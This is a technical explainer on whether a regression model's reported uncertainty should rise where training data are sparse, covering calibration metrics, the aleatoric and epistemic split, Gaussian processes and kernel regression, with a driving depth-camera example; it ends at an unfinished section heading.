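# Checking regression uncertainty against training data density and actual error

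## What uncertainty, density and error maps each show

Regression predicts a number from an input, such as a house price from a floor area or the distance to an obstacle from a photograph. Many regression models also report a predictive uncertainty, the spread around each prediction, as a standard deviation or an interval. For example, a model might predict that the car ahead is 20 metres away, with a standard deviation of 1 metre. Anyone who relies on that distance will want to know whether the standard deviation can be trusted. One common check is whether the reported spread grows where the model had little training data. This check is easy to run, but it shows less than its users often assume.

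Suppose a car has a single forward-facing camera, and a neural network estimates from each image how far away everything in view is. Its developers trained it mostly on clear daytime scenes, with some dusk and rain and almost no night scenes. Driving the car at night then creates a distribution shift, a difference between a model's training data and the data it encounters in use. Each night image is also an out-of-distribution input, meaning one unlike those in the training data. Rudner and Toner (2024), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, give a similar example of distribution shift, in which a self-driving car trained on San Francisco's roads encounters snow in Boston.

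*ROVR-Open-Dataset* (2025), which covers a large driving dataset, reports that depth-estimation networks are noticeably less accurate at night, and that in night and rain some produced a nearly featureless depth map. Poor visibility is also a practical safety concern. In October 2024 the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, opened an investigation into whether Tesla's FSD driving system fails to detect poor visibility and warn the driver. The file lists nine incidents, one of them fatal, and NHTSA has since upgraded the case to an engineering analysis.

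### Three maps over the same inputs

Uncertainty, density and error maps can all show the same points, such as a few thousand images from the car's first year on the road, plotted by brightness and rainfall. For most real models the plane is a projection of many input dimensions, though in remote sensing it can be the actual ground. An uncertainty map colours each point by the standard deviation that the network reports there. A density map colours each point by the number of training images nearby, and it becomes a density reference once someone uses it as the standard for judging the uncertainty map. An error map shows the gap between the predicted and the true distance.

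Measuring data density requires a definition of how close two inputs are. Comparing pixels works poorly, because two photographs of the same road taken a metre apart differ in almost every pixel. Researchers therefore often measure closeness in feature space, the internal numerical representation that a network computes from an input. The density map then depends on what the features capture. If they don't capture headlight glare, images full of glare will sit among ordinary ones, and the map will show plenty of data where a person looking at the photographs would find few similar examples.

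Comparing uncertainty with density tests whether the reported spread rises where training images are scarce. For the camera, the spread should be low in the bright, dry corner of the plane and high in the dark corner. The check is popular mostly because it needs only the training images and the new images, not the true distances, which at night have to be measured by driving a laser scanner around. There are also theoretical reasons to expect the two maps to match, at least for some models.

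Comparing the uncertainty and error maps tests calibration, which is how well the reported uncertainty matches the observed error it is meant to describe. Comparing either map with the density map cannot test calibration, because that comparison leaves out either the error or the uncertainty.

The remaining pairing, density with error, leaves out the model's uncertainty and tests whether predictions are worse where training data are scarce. They often are, but an empty, well-lit tunnel may be rare in the training set and still easy to measure, while distant cars on sunny motorways may be common but hard to measure. A model would be right to have low uncertainty for the tunnel and high uncertainty for the cars, but both results would fail the density check.

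*Bayesian Deep Neural Networks for Supervised Learning of Single-View Depth* (2021) shows a scene in which a depth network's uncertainty is very high only for a human figure, and the training data contained no humans. The density check looks for this match between high uncertainty and missing training data. In an indoor scene from *A Critical Synthesis of Uncertainty Quantification and Foundation Models* (2025), one method gave high uncertainty to the background but missed a substantial error on the backrest of a chair. A density map would probably have missed that error too, because chairs are common indoors.

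### Coverage, calibration and sharpness

The simplest test of uncertainty against error is coverage, the share of true values that fall inside the model's prediction intervals. For $n$ test inputs $x_i$ with true values $y_i$ and intervals running from $l(x_i)$ to $u(x_i)$,

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\big[\,l(x_i)\le y_i\le u(x_i)\,\big],$$

where the bracket counts 1 for a hit and 0 for a miss. If the camera's errors follow a Gaussian distribution, a prediction of 20 metres with a standard deviation of 1 metre gives a 90% interval from about 18.4 to 21.6 metres. Calibrated 90% intervals contain 90% of the true distances.

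Sharpness is how narrow the intervals are, whether or not they are calibrated. A model that always predicted distance to within 5 centimetres would be very sharp, but most of its intervals would miss the true distance. Widening every interval to span 0 to 500 metres would give excellent coverage but make the predictions useless for braking.

Coverage is an average, so it can hide poor performance under particular conditions. Suppose the test set has 900 daytime images and 100 night images, with one distance to check in each. If the 90% intervals contain 855 of the daytime distances (95%) and 45 of the night ones (45%), overall coverage is exactly 90%, even though the intervals miss more than half of the night distances. Later metrics try to detect this problem, and the basic remedy is to compute coverage separately for each condition that matters.

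Calibration can be poor even when conditions have not changed. *Calibrating the Uncertainty of Self-Supervised Monocular Depth without Labels* (Kim and Huang, 2026) compared predicted uncertainty with actual error on KITTI, a standard driving dataset. The errors of MonoProb, a published network, were 1.94 times the predicted uncertainty overall and more than three times in the nearest depth range, where a car has the least time to react. If the errors were Gaussian, 90% intervals built from an uncertainty 1.94 times too small would contain only about 60% of the true distances. Researchers had mostly scored such networks on whether they rank pixels correctly from small error to large, and halving every uncertainty does not change that ranking.

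Kim and Huang also estimated the overall correction constant without laser labels, using pairs of images from two side-by-side cameras. Their constant was within a factor of 1.08 of the label-based one for 16 of the 17 uncertainty estimates they tried. Calibration checks therefore do not always need conventional labels, but they do need a second measurement of the distance, which a count of training images does not provide.

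### Uncertainty from noise and uncertainty from ignorance

Researchers usually divide predictive uncertainty into aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from noise in the outcome, and epistemic uncertainty, which is uncertainty about the model itself. More data can reduce the epistemic part, but more data of the same kind does not remove the aleatoric part. Kendall and Gal (2017), in *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?*, found that aleatoric uncertainty was larger for distant points, reflective surfaces and the edges where one object hides another. Epistemic uncertainty was larger for things that were rare in training, such as people in a dataset of indoor scenes.

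For a model that yields a range of plausible parameter settings $\theta$, the usual split in regression is

$$\mathrm{Var}(y\mid x)=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_\theta\big[\mathrm{Var}(y\mid x,\theta)\big]}_{\text{aleatoric}}+\underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_\theta\big(\mathbb{E}[y\mid x,\theta]\big)}_{\text{epistemic}}.$$

Say five networks predict 18, 19, 20, 21 and 22 metres for the same image, each with a standard deviation of 1 metre. The average of their variances is 1 and the variance of their predictions is 2, so the total variance is 3 and the standard deviation is about 1.7 metres.

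A density check should compare training data density with epistemic uncertainty, the part that more data can reduce. More data does not remove noise, just as more photographs of distant cars will not make a distant car occupy more pixels. Total uncertainty includes this noise, so it can be high even in regions with many training examples, and that mismatch is not a fault in the model.

Researchers use the terms "aleatoric" and "epistemic" more loosely than the formula implies. According to the review chapter *Machine Learning* (2025), epistemic uncertainty in machine learning usually means uncertainty about a trained model's parameters, which is narrower than a general lack of knowledge. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) argues that two terms are too few for the many concepts researchers use them to describe, and that their meanings vary between researchers.

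### How models produce uncertainty

A Gaussian process uses a formula for how similar two inputs are, and assumes that similar inputs have similar outcomes. Its prediction is a weighted combination of the training outcomes. Its variance is small close to the training inputs and rises to a preset level far from them.

A mean-and-variance network has two outputs for each input, a prediction $\mu(x)$ and a variance $\sigma^2(x)$, and training minimizes

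$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\frac{(y_i-\mu(x_i))^2}{2\sigma^2(x_i)}+\frac{1}{2}\log\sigma^2(x_i)\right].$$

A large predicted variance reduces the penalty for a large error, but because of the logarithm, it increases the loss where errors are small. The network therefore learns to estimate aleatoric uncertainty without uncertainty labels.

A deep ensemble consists of several networks with the same architecture, each starting from different random weights and seeing the training data in a different order. According to *Prediction Accuracy & Reliability* (2024), these two differences provide enough variation. The networks' disagreement serves as a measure of epistemic uncertainty, but obtaining it requires training and running every network.

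Monte Carlo dropout needs only one network. Dropout switches off random units during training, and this method keeps it on at prediction time too. The spread of repeated predictions for the same image is the uncertainty estimate.

Evidential regression needs only one pass through one network. The network outputs the parameters of a distribution over possible means and variances, and simple formulas convert those parameters into aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty.

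Conformal prediction works with any trained model. It measures the model's errors on labelled examples held back from training, and sets intervals just wide enough to reach the chosen coverage. The coverage guarantee assumes that new data come from the same process as the old, as Rudner and Toner stress, so intervals set using daytime data are not guaranteed to reach that coverage on data collected at night.

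If a mean-and-variance network fits the wrong curve in some region, its predicted variance there comes out near the true noise plus the squared error of the mean. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, point out that a systematic error then looks like noise. An ensemble may not help, since networks that make the same mistake agree with one another. In a synthetic example with almost no noise and a hard-to-learn function, their deep ensemble overstated aleatoric uncertainty and understated epistemic uncertainty in the same place. Jiménez and colleagues add that all members of an ensemble are normally trained on the same training set, so their disagreement doesn't measure how much the prediction would change with a different sample.

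### The 2017 experiment

The study by Kendall and Gal did much to spread the expectation that epistemic uncertainty tracks training data. They trained a depth network on all, half and a quarter of the 400 training images in Make3D, a dataset with distances measured by a laser scanner. They estimated epistemic uncertainty with Monte Carlo dropout, using 50 predictions per image. They tested each network on Make3D's 134 test images, and also tested the quarter-data and full-data networks on NYUv2, an unrelated set of indoor scenes. The variances below are averages over all pixels.

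| Training data | Test data | Root-mean-square error | Aleatoric variance | Epistemic variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quarter of Make3D | Make3D | 5.76 | 0.506 | 7.73 |
| Half of Make3D | Make3D | 4.62 | 0.521 | 4.38 |
| All of Make3D | Make3D | 3.87 | 0.485 | 2.78 |
| Quarter of Make3D | NYUv2 | not given | 0.388 | 15.0 |
| All of Make3D | NYUv2 | not given | 0.461 | 4.87 |

Epistemic variance fell by almost two thirds as the training set grew fourfold. It was higher on the indoor scenes than on Make3D, nearly double for the network trained on a quarter of the data and about 1.75 times as high for the one trained on all of it. Aleatoric variance barely changed and was, if anything, slightly lower indoors. These results suggest that, for the camera in the car, epistemic uncertainty should rise after dark but aleatoric uncertainty should not.

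The results support that reading only partly. On Make3D, error and epistemic variance fell together, which is encouraging, but the trend rests on three averages. The paper reports no error for the indoor scenes, where uncertainty rises, so we can't tell whether it rose enough. The calibration plots don't show this either, because they come from the ordinary test set. The paper also doesn't estimate density at individual inputs. The full-data network's epistemic variance on unfamiliar indoor scenes (4.87) is lower than the quarter-data network's on familiar scenes (7.73), so a given epistemic variance does not correspond to a fixed distance from the training data.

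In a parallel experiment on labelling the pixels of street scenes, epistemic uncertainty again fell with more training data and jumped on the indoor images. But the aleatoric measure also more than doubled on the indoor images, from 0.111 to 0.264 for the network trained on the full training set.

Later work found exceptions to both halves of the pattern. In *On the Calibration of Epistemic Uncertainty*, Fellaji, Pennerath and colleagues (2024) trained image classifiers on steadily larger portions of three datasets and checked whether average epistemic uncertainty fell with each enlargement. With Monte Carlo dropout, it fell every time on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and 77% of the time on CIFAR10, a set of small photographs. With deep ensembles, it fell 42% of the time on CIFAR10. Fellaji and colleagues left open whether regression behaves the same way. In the regression experiments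 in *Deeply Uncertain* (2020), a dropout method's epistemic uncertainty stayed very small for most test points even as they moved away from the training data, while that of deep ensembles rose. Far enough from the training data, every method tested understated its uncertainty, including those whose uncertainty had risen.

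## Theory of when uncertainty should rise where data are thin

It is easier to see why uncertainty should depend on data density in Bayesian linear regression than in a neural network. Bayesian linear regression has an exact formula for predictive variance, while a network's reported uncertainty depends on its architecture and the approximation method as well as the training data. Park and Blei (2024), in *Density Uncertainty Layers for Reliable Uncertainty Estimation*, showed that this formula contains a rough density estimate of the training inputs, and proposed that neural networks should have the same property.

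### The variance of Bayesian linear regression

Linear regression treats each outcome as a weighted sum of the input's values plus noise, $y_i = w^\top x_i + \varepsilon_i$. We assume the noise is Gaussian with known variance $1/\beta$. The Bayesian version starts from a prior distribution over the unknown weights $w$, here a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance $1/\alpha$ for each weight.

Let the rows of the matrix $\mathbf{X}$ hold the $N$ training inputs, and let $\mathbf{y}$ hold the outcomes. Multiplying the prior by the probability of the outcomes gives the posterior distribution, whose logarithm is, up to a constant,

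$$-\frac{\beta}{2}\lVert \mathbf{y}-\mathbf{X}w\rVert^2-\frac{\alpha}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2 .$$

This expression is quadratic in $w$, so the posterior is also Gaussian. Its inverse covariance comes from the terms that are quadratic in the weights:

$$\Lambda=\beta\,\mathbf{X}^\top\mathbf{X}+\alpha I .$$

The prediction at a new input $x$ is $w^\top x$, which has variance $x^\top\Lambda^{-1}x$. Adding the noise gives

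$$\mathrm{Var}[y\mid x]=\underbrace{\frac{1}{\beta}}_{\text{aleatoric}}+\underbrace{x^\top\Lambda^{-1}x}_{\text{epistemic}} .$$

The training outcomes affect the predictions but do not appear in this variance, so the variance cannot reflect a bad fit. If every outcome were replaced with a random number and $\beta$ stayed the same, the fitted line would change but the reported uncertainty would not.

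To bring out the link with density, Park and Blei define

$$\Sigma=\frac{1}{N}\Big(\mathbf{X}^\top\mathbf{X}+\frac{\alpha}{\beta}I\Big),\qquad E(x)=\tfrac12\,x^\top\Sigma^{-1}x .$$

Then $\Lambda=\beta N\Sigma$, and the variance becomes

$$\mathrm{Var}[y\mid x]=\frac{1}{\beta}+\frac{2}{\beta N}\,E(x).$$

The matrix $\Sigma$ is the spread of the training inputs around zero, plus a small contribution from the prior. $E(x)$ is an energy function, meaning the negative logarithm of a density that need not sum to 1. Here the density is proportional to $\exp(-E(x))$, a Gaussian with mean 0 and covariance $\Sigma$. An input in the tails of that Gaussian has high energy and therefore high predictive variance. The factor $1/N$ shrinks the whole epistemic term as the training set grows.

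### The density uncertainty criterion

Park and Blei turn this property into a requirement for other models. Take a model $f(x;\theta)$ with a distribution $q(\theta)$ over its parameters, and a non-negative energy function $E$ fitted to the training inputs. The model meets the density uncertainty criterion if

$$\mathrm{Var}_{q(\theta)}[f(x;\theta)]\propto E(x)\quad\text{for all }x .$$

The left-hand side excludes noise in the outcome, so the criterion concerns epistemic uncertainty. The criterion also sets how fast uncertainty should rise as density falls. Energy is the negative natural logarithm of density, so a thousandfold drop in density raises energy by only about 6.9.

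The density uncertainty layer is a network layer built to satisfy this rule. It keeps a Gaussian energy function for its own inputs $h$, and its $j$-th unit computes

$$f_j(h)=w_j\cdot h+\epsilon_j\sqrt{E(h)}+\eta_j ,$$

where $\epsilon_j$ and $\eta_j$ are random noise with variances $\gamma_j$ and $\delta_j$. The variance of the output is then $\gamma_jE(h)+\delta_j$, and the constant $\delta_j$ can count as part of the energy. Common patterns of activation receive little noise and rare ones receive more. Training fits the weights and noise levels to the outcomes, and at the same time fits each layer's energy function to the activations that reach it. At prediction time, the user runs the network several times with fresh noise and measures the spread.

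The guarantee is weaker for a whole network. Park and Blei derive a lower bound on the output variance of residual networks, in which each layer adds its output to its input. The bound is a constant times the expected sum of the layers' energies. A high-energy input therefore cannot have very low variance, but the bound allows a low-energy input to have high variance. Beyond the first layer, the energies describe activations inside the network, so the criterion concerns density in feature space.

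The toy test of the density uncertainty network has one input dimension. The training inputs are spread evenly over $[-4,-2]$ and $[2,4]$, with nothing in between, and the outcome is $x^3$ plus noise. Each network has one hidden layer of 50 units. The density uncertainty network reported more uncertainty in the gap than at the data. Among the alternatives, uncertainty in the gap collapsed under mean-field variational inference, which gives every weight its own independent Gaussian, and stayed flat under two methods that multiply activations by random noise.

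Input energy alone cannot explain that result. Park and Blei normalized the inputs to mean 0, so the first layer's energy is proportional to $x^2$ and is lowest at $x=0$, in the middle of the gap. The extra uncertainty must come from later layers, where an input from the gap can produce a combination of hidden activations that is rare in training. Park and Blei also compared uncertainty with density by eye. They reported no errors for the gap, so their test doesn't show whether the larger uncertainty was about the right size.

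The flat and collapsed results come partly from approximate inference. *'In-Between' Uncertainty in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2019) ran a similar test with two clusters of points on a noisy sine wave. Mean-field inference gave error bars of similar size in the gap and at the data, while Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a slow sampling method that comes much closer to the true posterior, gave wider ones in the gap. *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2019) reports that Monte Carlo dropout also loses the extra uncertainty between clusters. Better inference is therefore another way to raise uncertainty in a gap, without adding a density model.

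Park and Blei test mostly on image classification. The table gives expected calibration error, the average gap between a classifier's confidence and its accuracy, for two network sizes. CIFAR-100 is similar to CIFAR-10 but harder, with 100 classes.

| Network | Dataset | Density uncertainty layers | Best alternative tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-14 | CIFAR-10 | 0.004 | 0.013 |
| ResNet-14 | CIFAR-100 | 0.011 | 0.041 |
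| Wide ResNet-28 | CIFAR-10 | 0.010 | 0.011 |
| Wide ResNet-28 | CIFAR-100 | 0.029 | 0.032 |

The advantage is large for the small network and nearly disappears for the big one. None of the comparisons includes a deep ensemble.

Compared with three alternatives, the new layers had the lowest error and the best likelihood on six of nine standard regression datasets. Several of those margins are smaller than the variation between random splits, and an alternative beat the layers on each of the two largest datasets. Both measures were best on the same six datasets, so better predictions may account for much of the gain in likelihood. The random splits also drew test inputs from the same regions as the training inputs, so the benchmark is a weak test of uncertainty where training data are missing.

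Park and Blei also tested whether networks trained on CIFAR could recognize photographs of house numbers as out-of-distribution. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, their method scored 0.893 after training on CIFAR-10 and 0.800 after CIFAR-100, against 0.880 and 0.681 for the best alternatives. Their method measured how far one layer's energy deviated from its usual value, whereas the alternatives used the classifier's highest predicted probability. The result supports using the energy function to detect unusual images, but the experiment didn't test predictive variance, which is what the criterion is about.

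### Two clusters and a straight line

The energy in linear regression measures distance from a fitted Gaussian, and real inputs are often not Gaussian. Suppose 50 training inputs lie at $-3$ and 50 at $3$. The noise variance is 1, the prior is flat (that is, $\alpha$ is 0), and the model has an intercept as well as a slope, so each input enters as the pair $(1,x)$. Then $\mathbf{X}^\top\mathbf{X}$ is a diagonal matrix with entries 100 and 900, and

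$$\mathrm{Var}[y\mid x]=1+\frac{1}{100}+\frac{x^2}{900}.$$

The predictive variance is 1.01 at 0, 1.02 at 3 and 1.05 at 6, so it is lowest in the middle of the six-unit gap, where there are no data. The energy has the same ordering, with values of 0.5, 1 and 2.5. A Gaussian fitted to these inputs has mean 0 and standard deviation 3, and its density at 0 is about 1.6 times its density at 3, where half of the data are.

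If the true function is a straight line, these variances are correct. The prediction at 0 is the average of the two cluster means, so it uses all 100 outcomes and has estimation variance 1/100. The prediction at 3 depends only on the 50 outcomes there, so its variance is 1/50. The prediction at 6 is an extrapolation, and the effect of any error in the slope grows with distance.

A general result for straight lines makes the same point. Gregory (2025), in *STAT 824 Lec 04 slides*, considers inputs between 0 and 1 with variance at least $S$. The expected squared error of the fitted line is then at most

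$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\Big(1+\frac{1}{S}\Big)$$

at every point in that range, where $\sigma^2$ is the noise variance. The bound depends on the number of inputs and how spread out they are, but the local density at the point of prediction doesn't appear in it.

D'Angelo and Henning (2021), in *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks*, give an even starker example, in which a model allows only two candidate functions that differ at every input. Once data from any one region have determined which function is true, no epistemic uncertainty remains at any input, however far it is from the data.

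The same low variance is misleading if the straight-line assumption is wrong. Suppose the true function is $9-x^2$. It equals 0 at both clusters, so the fitted line will be close to 0 everywhere, but the true value at $x=0$ is 9. The model's standard deviation there is about 1, so its prediction is off by about nine standard deviations, and nothing in the training data would have revealed the error.

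Adding a squared term changes the answer. With a flat prior, infinitely many parabolas then fit the two clusters equally well, so the variance at 0 is infinite. Park and Blei's toy inputs are less extreme because each cluster covers an interval. For 100 inputs spread evenly over those two intervals and noise variance 1, a straight line has an estimation variance of about 0.010 at 0, the middle of the gap, and 0.020 at 3, the centre of a cluster. For a cubic polynomial, the figures are about 0.082 and 0.022, so the variance in the gap is almost four times that at the cluster's centre, rather than half. The cubic's variance is even higher at the edge of the data, about 0.107 at 4.

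### Gaussian processes and the length scale

A Gaussian process makes a weaker assumption about the function than a straight line does. Its formula for similarity is the kernel function $k$. The most common choice, the squared exponential or RBF kernel, is

$$k(x,x')=\exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert x-x'\rVert^2}{2\ell^2}\right),$$

where the length scale $\ell$ sets how far one observation's influence reaches. The epistemic variance is

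$$\sigma^2(x)=k(x,x)-\mathbf{k}(x)^\top\big(\mathbf{K}+\sigma_n^2I\big)^{-1}\mathbf{k}(x).$$

Here $\mathbf{k}(x)$ lists the similarities between $x$ and the training inputs, $\mathbf{K}$ holds the similarities among the training inputs, and $\sigma_n^2$ is the noise variance. The first term is the uncertainty without any data, and the second is how much the data reduce it. As in linear regression, the formula does not include the outcomes, although people usually choose $\ell$ by fitting it to them.

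For the two clusters, with a noise variance of 1 and the kernel above, the epistemic variances are as follows.

| Model | At 0 (the gap) | At 3 (a cluster) | At 6 (outside) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 0.010 | 0.020 | 0.050 |
| Gaussian process, $\ell=10$ | 0.015 | 0.019 | 0.064 |
| Gaussian process, $\ell=3$ | 0.363 | 0.020 | 0.635 |
| Gaussian process, $\ell=1$ | 1.000 | 0.020 | 1.000 |

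All four models give nearly the same uncertainty at the cluster, but they differ by a factor of 100 in the gap. With a short length scale, the process is as uncertain in the gap as if there were no data. With a length scale of 10, it behaves much like the straight line, and its variance is again lower in the gap than at the data.

D'Angelo and Henning explain why the RBF kernel does so well on density checks. Training data reduce the epistemic uncertainty by a term that resembles a kernel density estimate, which measures density by placing a small bump on every training point and adding the bumps. Loosely, the epistemic uncertainty is a constant minus the density. They caution that such density estimates get much worse as the number of input dimensions rises.

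The analogy also depends on the kernel. A Bayesian neural network with infinitely many units per layer is equivalent to a Gaussian process, so D'Angelo and Henning could study such networks with exact inference. For ReLU units, the most common kind, the prior variance differs between inputs and similarity doesn't track distance, so the analogy with density fails. The two researchers trained a ReLU model to separate pairs of handwritten digits, treating the labels as numbers. The most uncertain test digit had much higher uncertainty than the least uncertain picture of clothing, a kind of image absent from training. The ranges therefore overlap even when inference is exact, though comparing two extremes doesn't show how often a digit is more uncertain than a picture of clothing.

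Lederer, Umlauft and Hirche (2021), in *Uniform Error and Posterior Variance Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression*, give a precise link between variance and a count of nearby points. They wanted safety guarantees for controlling machines such as robot arms with learned models. If a kernel depends only on distance and falls as distance grows, and $m$ training inputs lie within distance $\rho$ of $x$, then

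$$\sigma^2(x)\le k(0)-\frac{k(\rho)^2}{k(0)+\sigma_n^2/m}.$$

Many close neighbours force the variance at a point down, but a point with few can still have low variance. In the two-cluster example with $\ell=3$, all 100 points lie within distance 3 of the gap's centre, and the bound is 0.636 while the actual variance is 0.363. Lederer and colleagues also show that dense data along a line through a point are enough for the variance there to fall to zero, even if the data are not dense all around it.

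How steeply variance rises as density falls depends on the smoothness that the kernel assumes. Pauwels, Bach and Vert (2018), in *Relating Leverage Scores and Density using Regularized Christoffel Functions*, studied leverage scores, which measure how much each observation matters to a fitted function. The variance of a Gaussian process is a multiple of such a score computed from the training sample. For kernels that assume functions with $s$ well-behaved derivatives in $d$ input dimensions, where $s$ exceeds $d/2$, they proved that in the limit of weak regularization

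$$\text{leverage}(x)\propto p(x)^{\,d/(2s)-1},$$

where $p(x)$ is the density of the inputs. With one input dimension and $s=6$, a tenfold drop in density raises the score about eightfold. With ten dimensions and the same $s$, it raises the score by less than half. The energy in Park and Blei's criterion follows the logarithm of density instead. All three accounts of density (the constant minus density, the power law and the logarithm) have uncertainty rising as density falls, but they disagree about how much, so a score that rewards one particular curve will penalize models that are right under another.

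These results concern variance, and linking them to actual error requires a further assumption. For data without noise, *Gaussian Processes and Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces* (2025) states that the standard deviation at $x$ exactly equals the largest error that interpolation could make there, over all functions of size 1 in the family defined by the kernel, where size measures roughness. If the true function belongs to this family, the error is at most the standard deviation times the function's size, though it may be far smaller. This bound is not guaranteed for functions outside the family.

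A model can do worse on the density check because its assumptions suit the data better. D'Angelo and Henning fitted data with a known repeating pattern, once with the RBF kernel and once with a kernel that assumes repetition. The repeating kernel's uncertainty did not follow the density of the data, because each cycle gives information about all the others. Its mean squared error on held-out data was 0.014, compared with 0.029 for the RBF kernel, though the spreads across runs overlap.

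### Error in kernel regression

Kernel regression shows how much density contributes to error when the model assumes little about the function. It predicts by averaging the outcomes of nearby training points, giving closer points more weight, and a bandwidth $h$ sets how wide the neighbourhood is. The version described here fits a short straight line in each neighbourhood. With one input dimension, a large sample and a small bandwidth, its expected squared error as an estimate of the true function $m(x)$ is approximately

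$$\underbrace{\Big(\tfrac{h^2}{2}\,\mu_K\,m''(x)\Big)^2}_{\text{squared bias}}+\underbrace{\frac{\sigma^2(x)\,R(K)}{n\,h\,p(x)}}_{\text{estimation variance}} .$$

For a Gaussian kernel, the constants are $\mu_K=1$ and $R(K)=1/(2\sqrt{\pi})\approx0.282$. Bias arises because averaging flattens peaks and fills in valleys, and it grows with the curvature $m''(x)$. Variance arises because the average includes a limited number of noisy outcomes, and this number is roughly proportional to $n\,h\,p(x)$.

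With $n=1000$, $h=0.1$ and a noise variance of 1, the estimation variance is about 0.003 where the density is 1 and about 0.056 where it is 0.05. A density check is meant to detect this increase. Here the variance is exactly inversely proportional to the density, so one twentieth of the density gives twenty times the variance.

The total variance in predicting a new outcome also includes the noise in that outcome. In the sparse region, it is about 1.056. If the noise variance in the dense region is raised to 9, the estimation variance there rises to about 0.025, still less than half of the sparse region's, but the total variance is about 9.025. A model that reported total uncertainty correctly would give the dense region a variance more than eight times as high as the sparse region's, and would fail the density check badly.

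Separating out the epistemic part doesn't fully solve this problem, because the estimation variance depends on the ratio of noise variance to density (*Kernel regression estimation I*). If the noise variance in the dense region were 25, its estimation variance would be about 0.071, higher than the sparse region's 0.056, even though the dense region has twenty times as much data. Density ranks regions correctly by epistemic uncertainty only when their noise is about equally strong or when density varies more than noise does.

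Bias can also upset the ordering. Suppose the true function in the dense region is a sine wave that rises and falls by 1 over each unit of $x$. At its peak, the approximate squared bias is 0.039, about fourteen times the estimation variance. Their sum is 0.042, not far below the 0.056 for a straight stretch in the sparse region. The curve is therefore almost as hard to estimate at the peak as on the straight stretch, despite the large difference in data density.

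Reported uncertainty usually leaves this bias out. Chen (2025), in *Lecture 7*, notes that the standard interval for kernel regression has the right coverage for the average fitted curve, which differs from the true curve when there is bias. Resampling the data helps estimate the variance much more than the bias, because every resampled fit flattens the same peak. Jiménez and colleagues argue that bias is as central to epistemic uncertainty as variance, and show that regularization commonly used in neural networks can distort uncertainty estimates even when the network could represent the true function.

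Density also affects the bias in the simpler version of kernel regression, which takes a plain weighted average. The bias there has an extra term proportional to $m'(x)p'(x)/p(x)$, where $p'(x)$ is the slope of the density. Where the curve is steep and most of the training points lie on one side, the average is pulled towards the values on that side. Fitting a local line instead removes this term.

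The approximation assumes that the density is above zero, so it applies to thin data but not to true gaps. In a gap such as the one between the two clusters, a narrow enough neighbourhood contains no data points to average, so any prediction or uncertainty must come from an assumption about the function's shape.

### What density can explain

Density can directly explain only one component of uncertainty, estimation variance, and only under fairly specific conditions. The model must learn mainly from nearby points, and the density estimate must define nearness the same way the model does. For the two clusters, a density estimate with kernels of width 10 would show no gap, while a Gaussian process with a length scale of 1 would be as uncertain in the gap as if it had no data. Noise must also be roughly constant across the inputs. Treating the result as evidence about error also requires assuming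 that bias is small.

A density check on the car's camera can compare day and night images at the same true distance, since pooling near and distant cars would mix differences in noise with differences in data. Matching distances only partly separates the two, because darkness also adds noise to an image. If epistemic uncertainty still doesn't rise at night, the network may be overconfident, or what it learned from daytime images may hold equally well after dark. Distances measured at night are needed to tell which explanation is right.

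## Studies of the metrics that test uncertainty against error

The camera's developers could test its uncertainty directly against its errors if they had measured distances for the night images. Researchers have at least a dozen metrics for such tests, and a model can do well on one and badly on another. Most of these metrics also have the same weakness as coverage, because they average over the whole test set.

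### Quantile calibration error

Kuleshov, Fenner and Ermon (2018), in *Accurate Uncertainties for Deep Learning Using Calibrated Regression*, extended the idea of coverage from one interval to every probability level. Let $F_t(y)$ be the probability that the model gives, for test case $t$, to a value of $y$ or less. For each of $m$ levels $p_j$, the observed frequency over $T$ cases is

$$\hat p_j=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbf{1}\big[F_t(y_t)\le p_j\big].$$

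If the model is calibrated, about 10% of the true distances fall below its predicted 10% quantiles, 20% below its 20% quantiles, and so on. The quantile calibration error adds up the squared gaps,

$$\text{cal}=\sum_{j=1}^{m}w_j\,(p_j-\hat p_j)^2,$$

usually with every weight $w_j$ equal to 1. Dheur and Ben Taieb (2024), in *Probabilistic Calibration by Design for Neural Network Regression*, use the average absolute gap over 100 levels, which is easier to read: 0.03 means that the frequencies are off by three percentage points on average.

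Kuleshov and colleagues also proposed recalibrating a trained model by using held-out labelled data to relabel its quantiles. For example, if only 80 of 100 true values fall below the predicted 95% quantile, that quantile becomes the 80% quantile. On a fuel-economy dataset, recalibration cut the calibration error of a Bayesian neural network from 0.102 to 0.021 but raised that of Bayesian linear regression from 0.053 to 0.057.

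A model can pass the quantile test without using its inputs. Kuleshov and colleagues point out that a model that always predicts the overall distribution of outcomes is calibrated, so they also measured sharpness.

### Random uncertainty that passes the quantile test

The quantile test also ignores whether the larger uncertainties belong to the harder cases, and measuring sharpness doesn't solve this. Suppose a model's errors all come from one Gaussian distribution with standard deviation 1, but the model reports a standard deviation of either 0.5 or 2, chosen at random with equal probability for each case. Its 90% intervals contain 59% of the true values when it reports 0.5 and 99.9% when it reports 2, or 79% overall. Widening every interval by a factor of about 1.56 brings the overall coverage to 90%, but half of the cases, still chosen at random, then have 80% coverage and the other half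 nearly 100%. Recalibration can correct the overall coverage in this way at every confidence level.

Levi, Gispan and colleagues demonstrated this by experiment in *Evaluating and Calibrating Uncertainty Prediction in Regression Tasks* (2019). They generated 50,000 training examples in which the noise grew with the input, and trained a network to predict the outcome. For each example, they drew the reported standard deviation at random between 1 and 10. After recalibration on 6,000 separate examples, the observed frequencies matched the nominal levels almost perfectly, while the reported standard deviations remained unrelated to the true ones. The same happened with an object detector on KITTI road scenes when the detector's uncertainty output had random, untrained weights.

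Levi and colleagues also constructed a case that needs no recalibration. The outcomes are standard Gaussian, and the model predicts a Cauchy distribution (a bell-shaped curve with very heavy tails) whose width is the absolute value of an independent standard Gaussian variable. The ratio of two such variables is standard Cauchy, so the model is exactly calibrated at every level. The fault is therefore in the definition of calibration, so a better recalibration method would not fix it.

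### Squared error in bins of reported uncertainty

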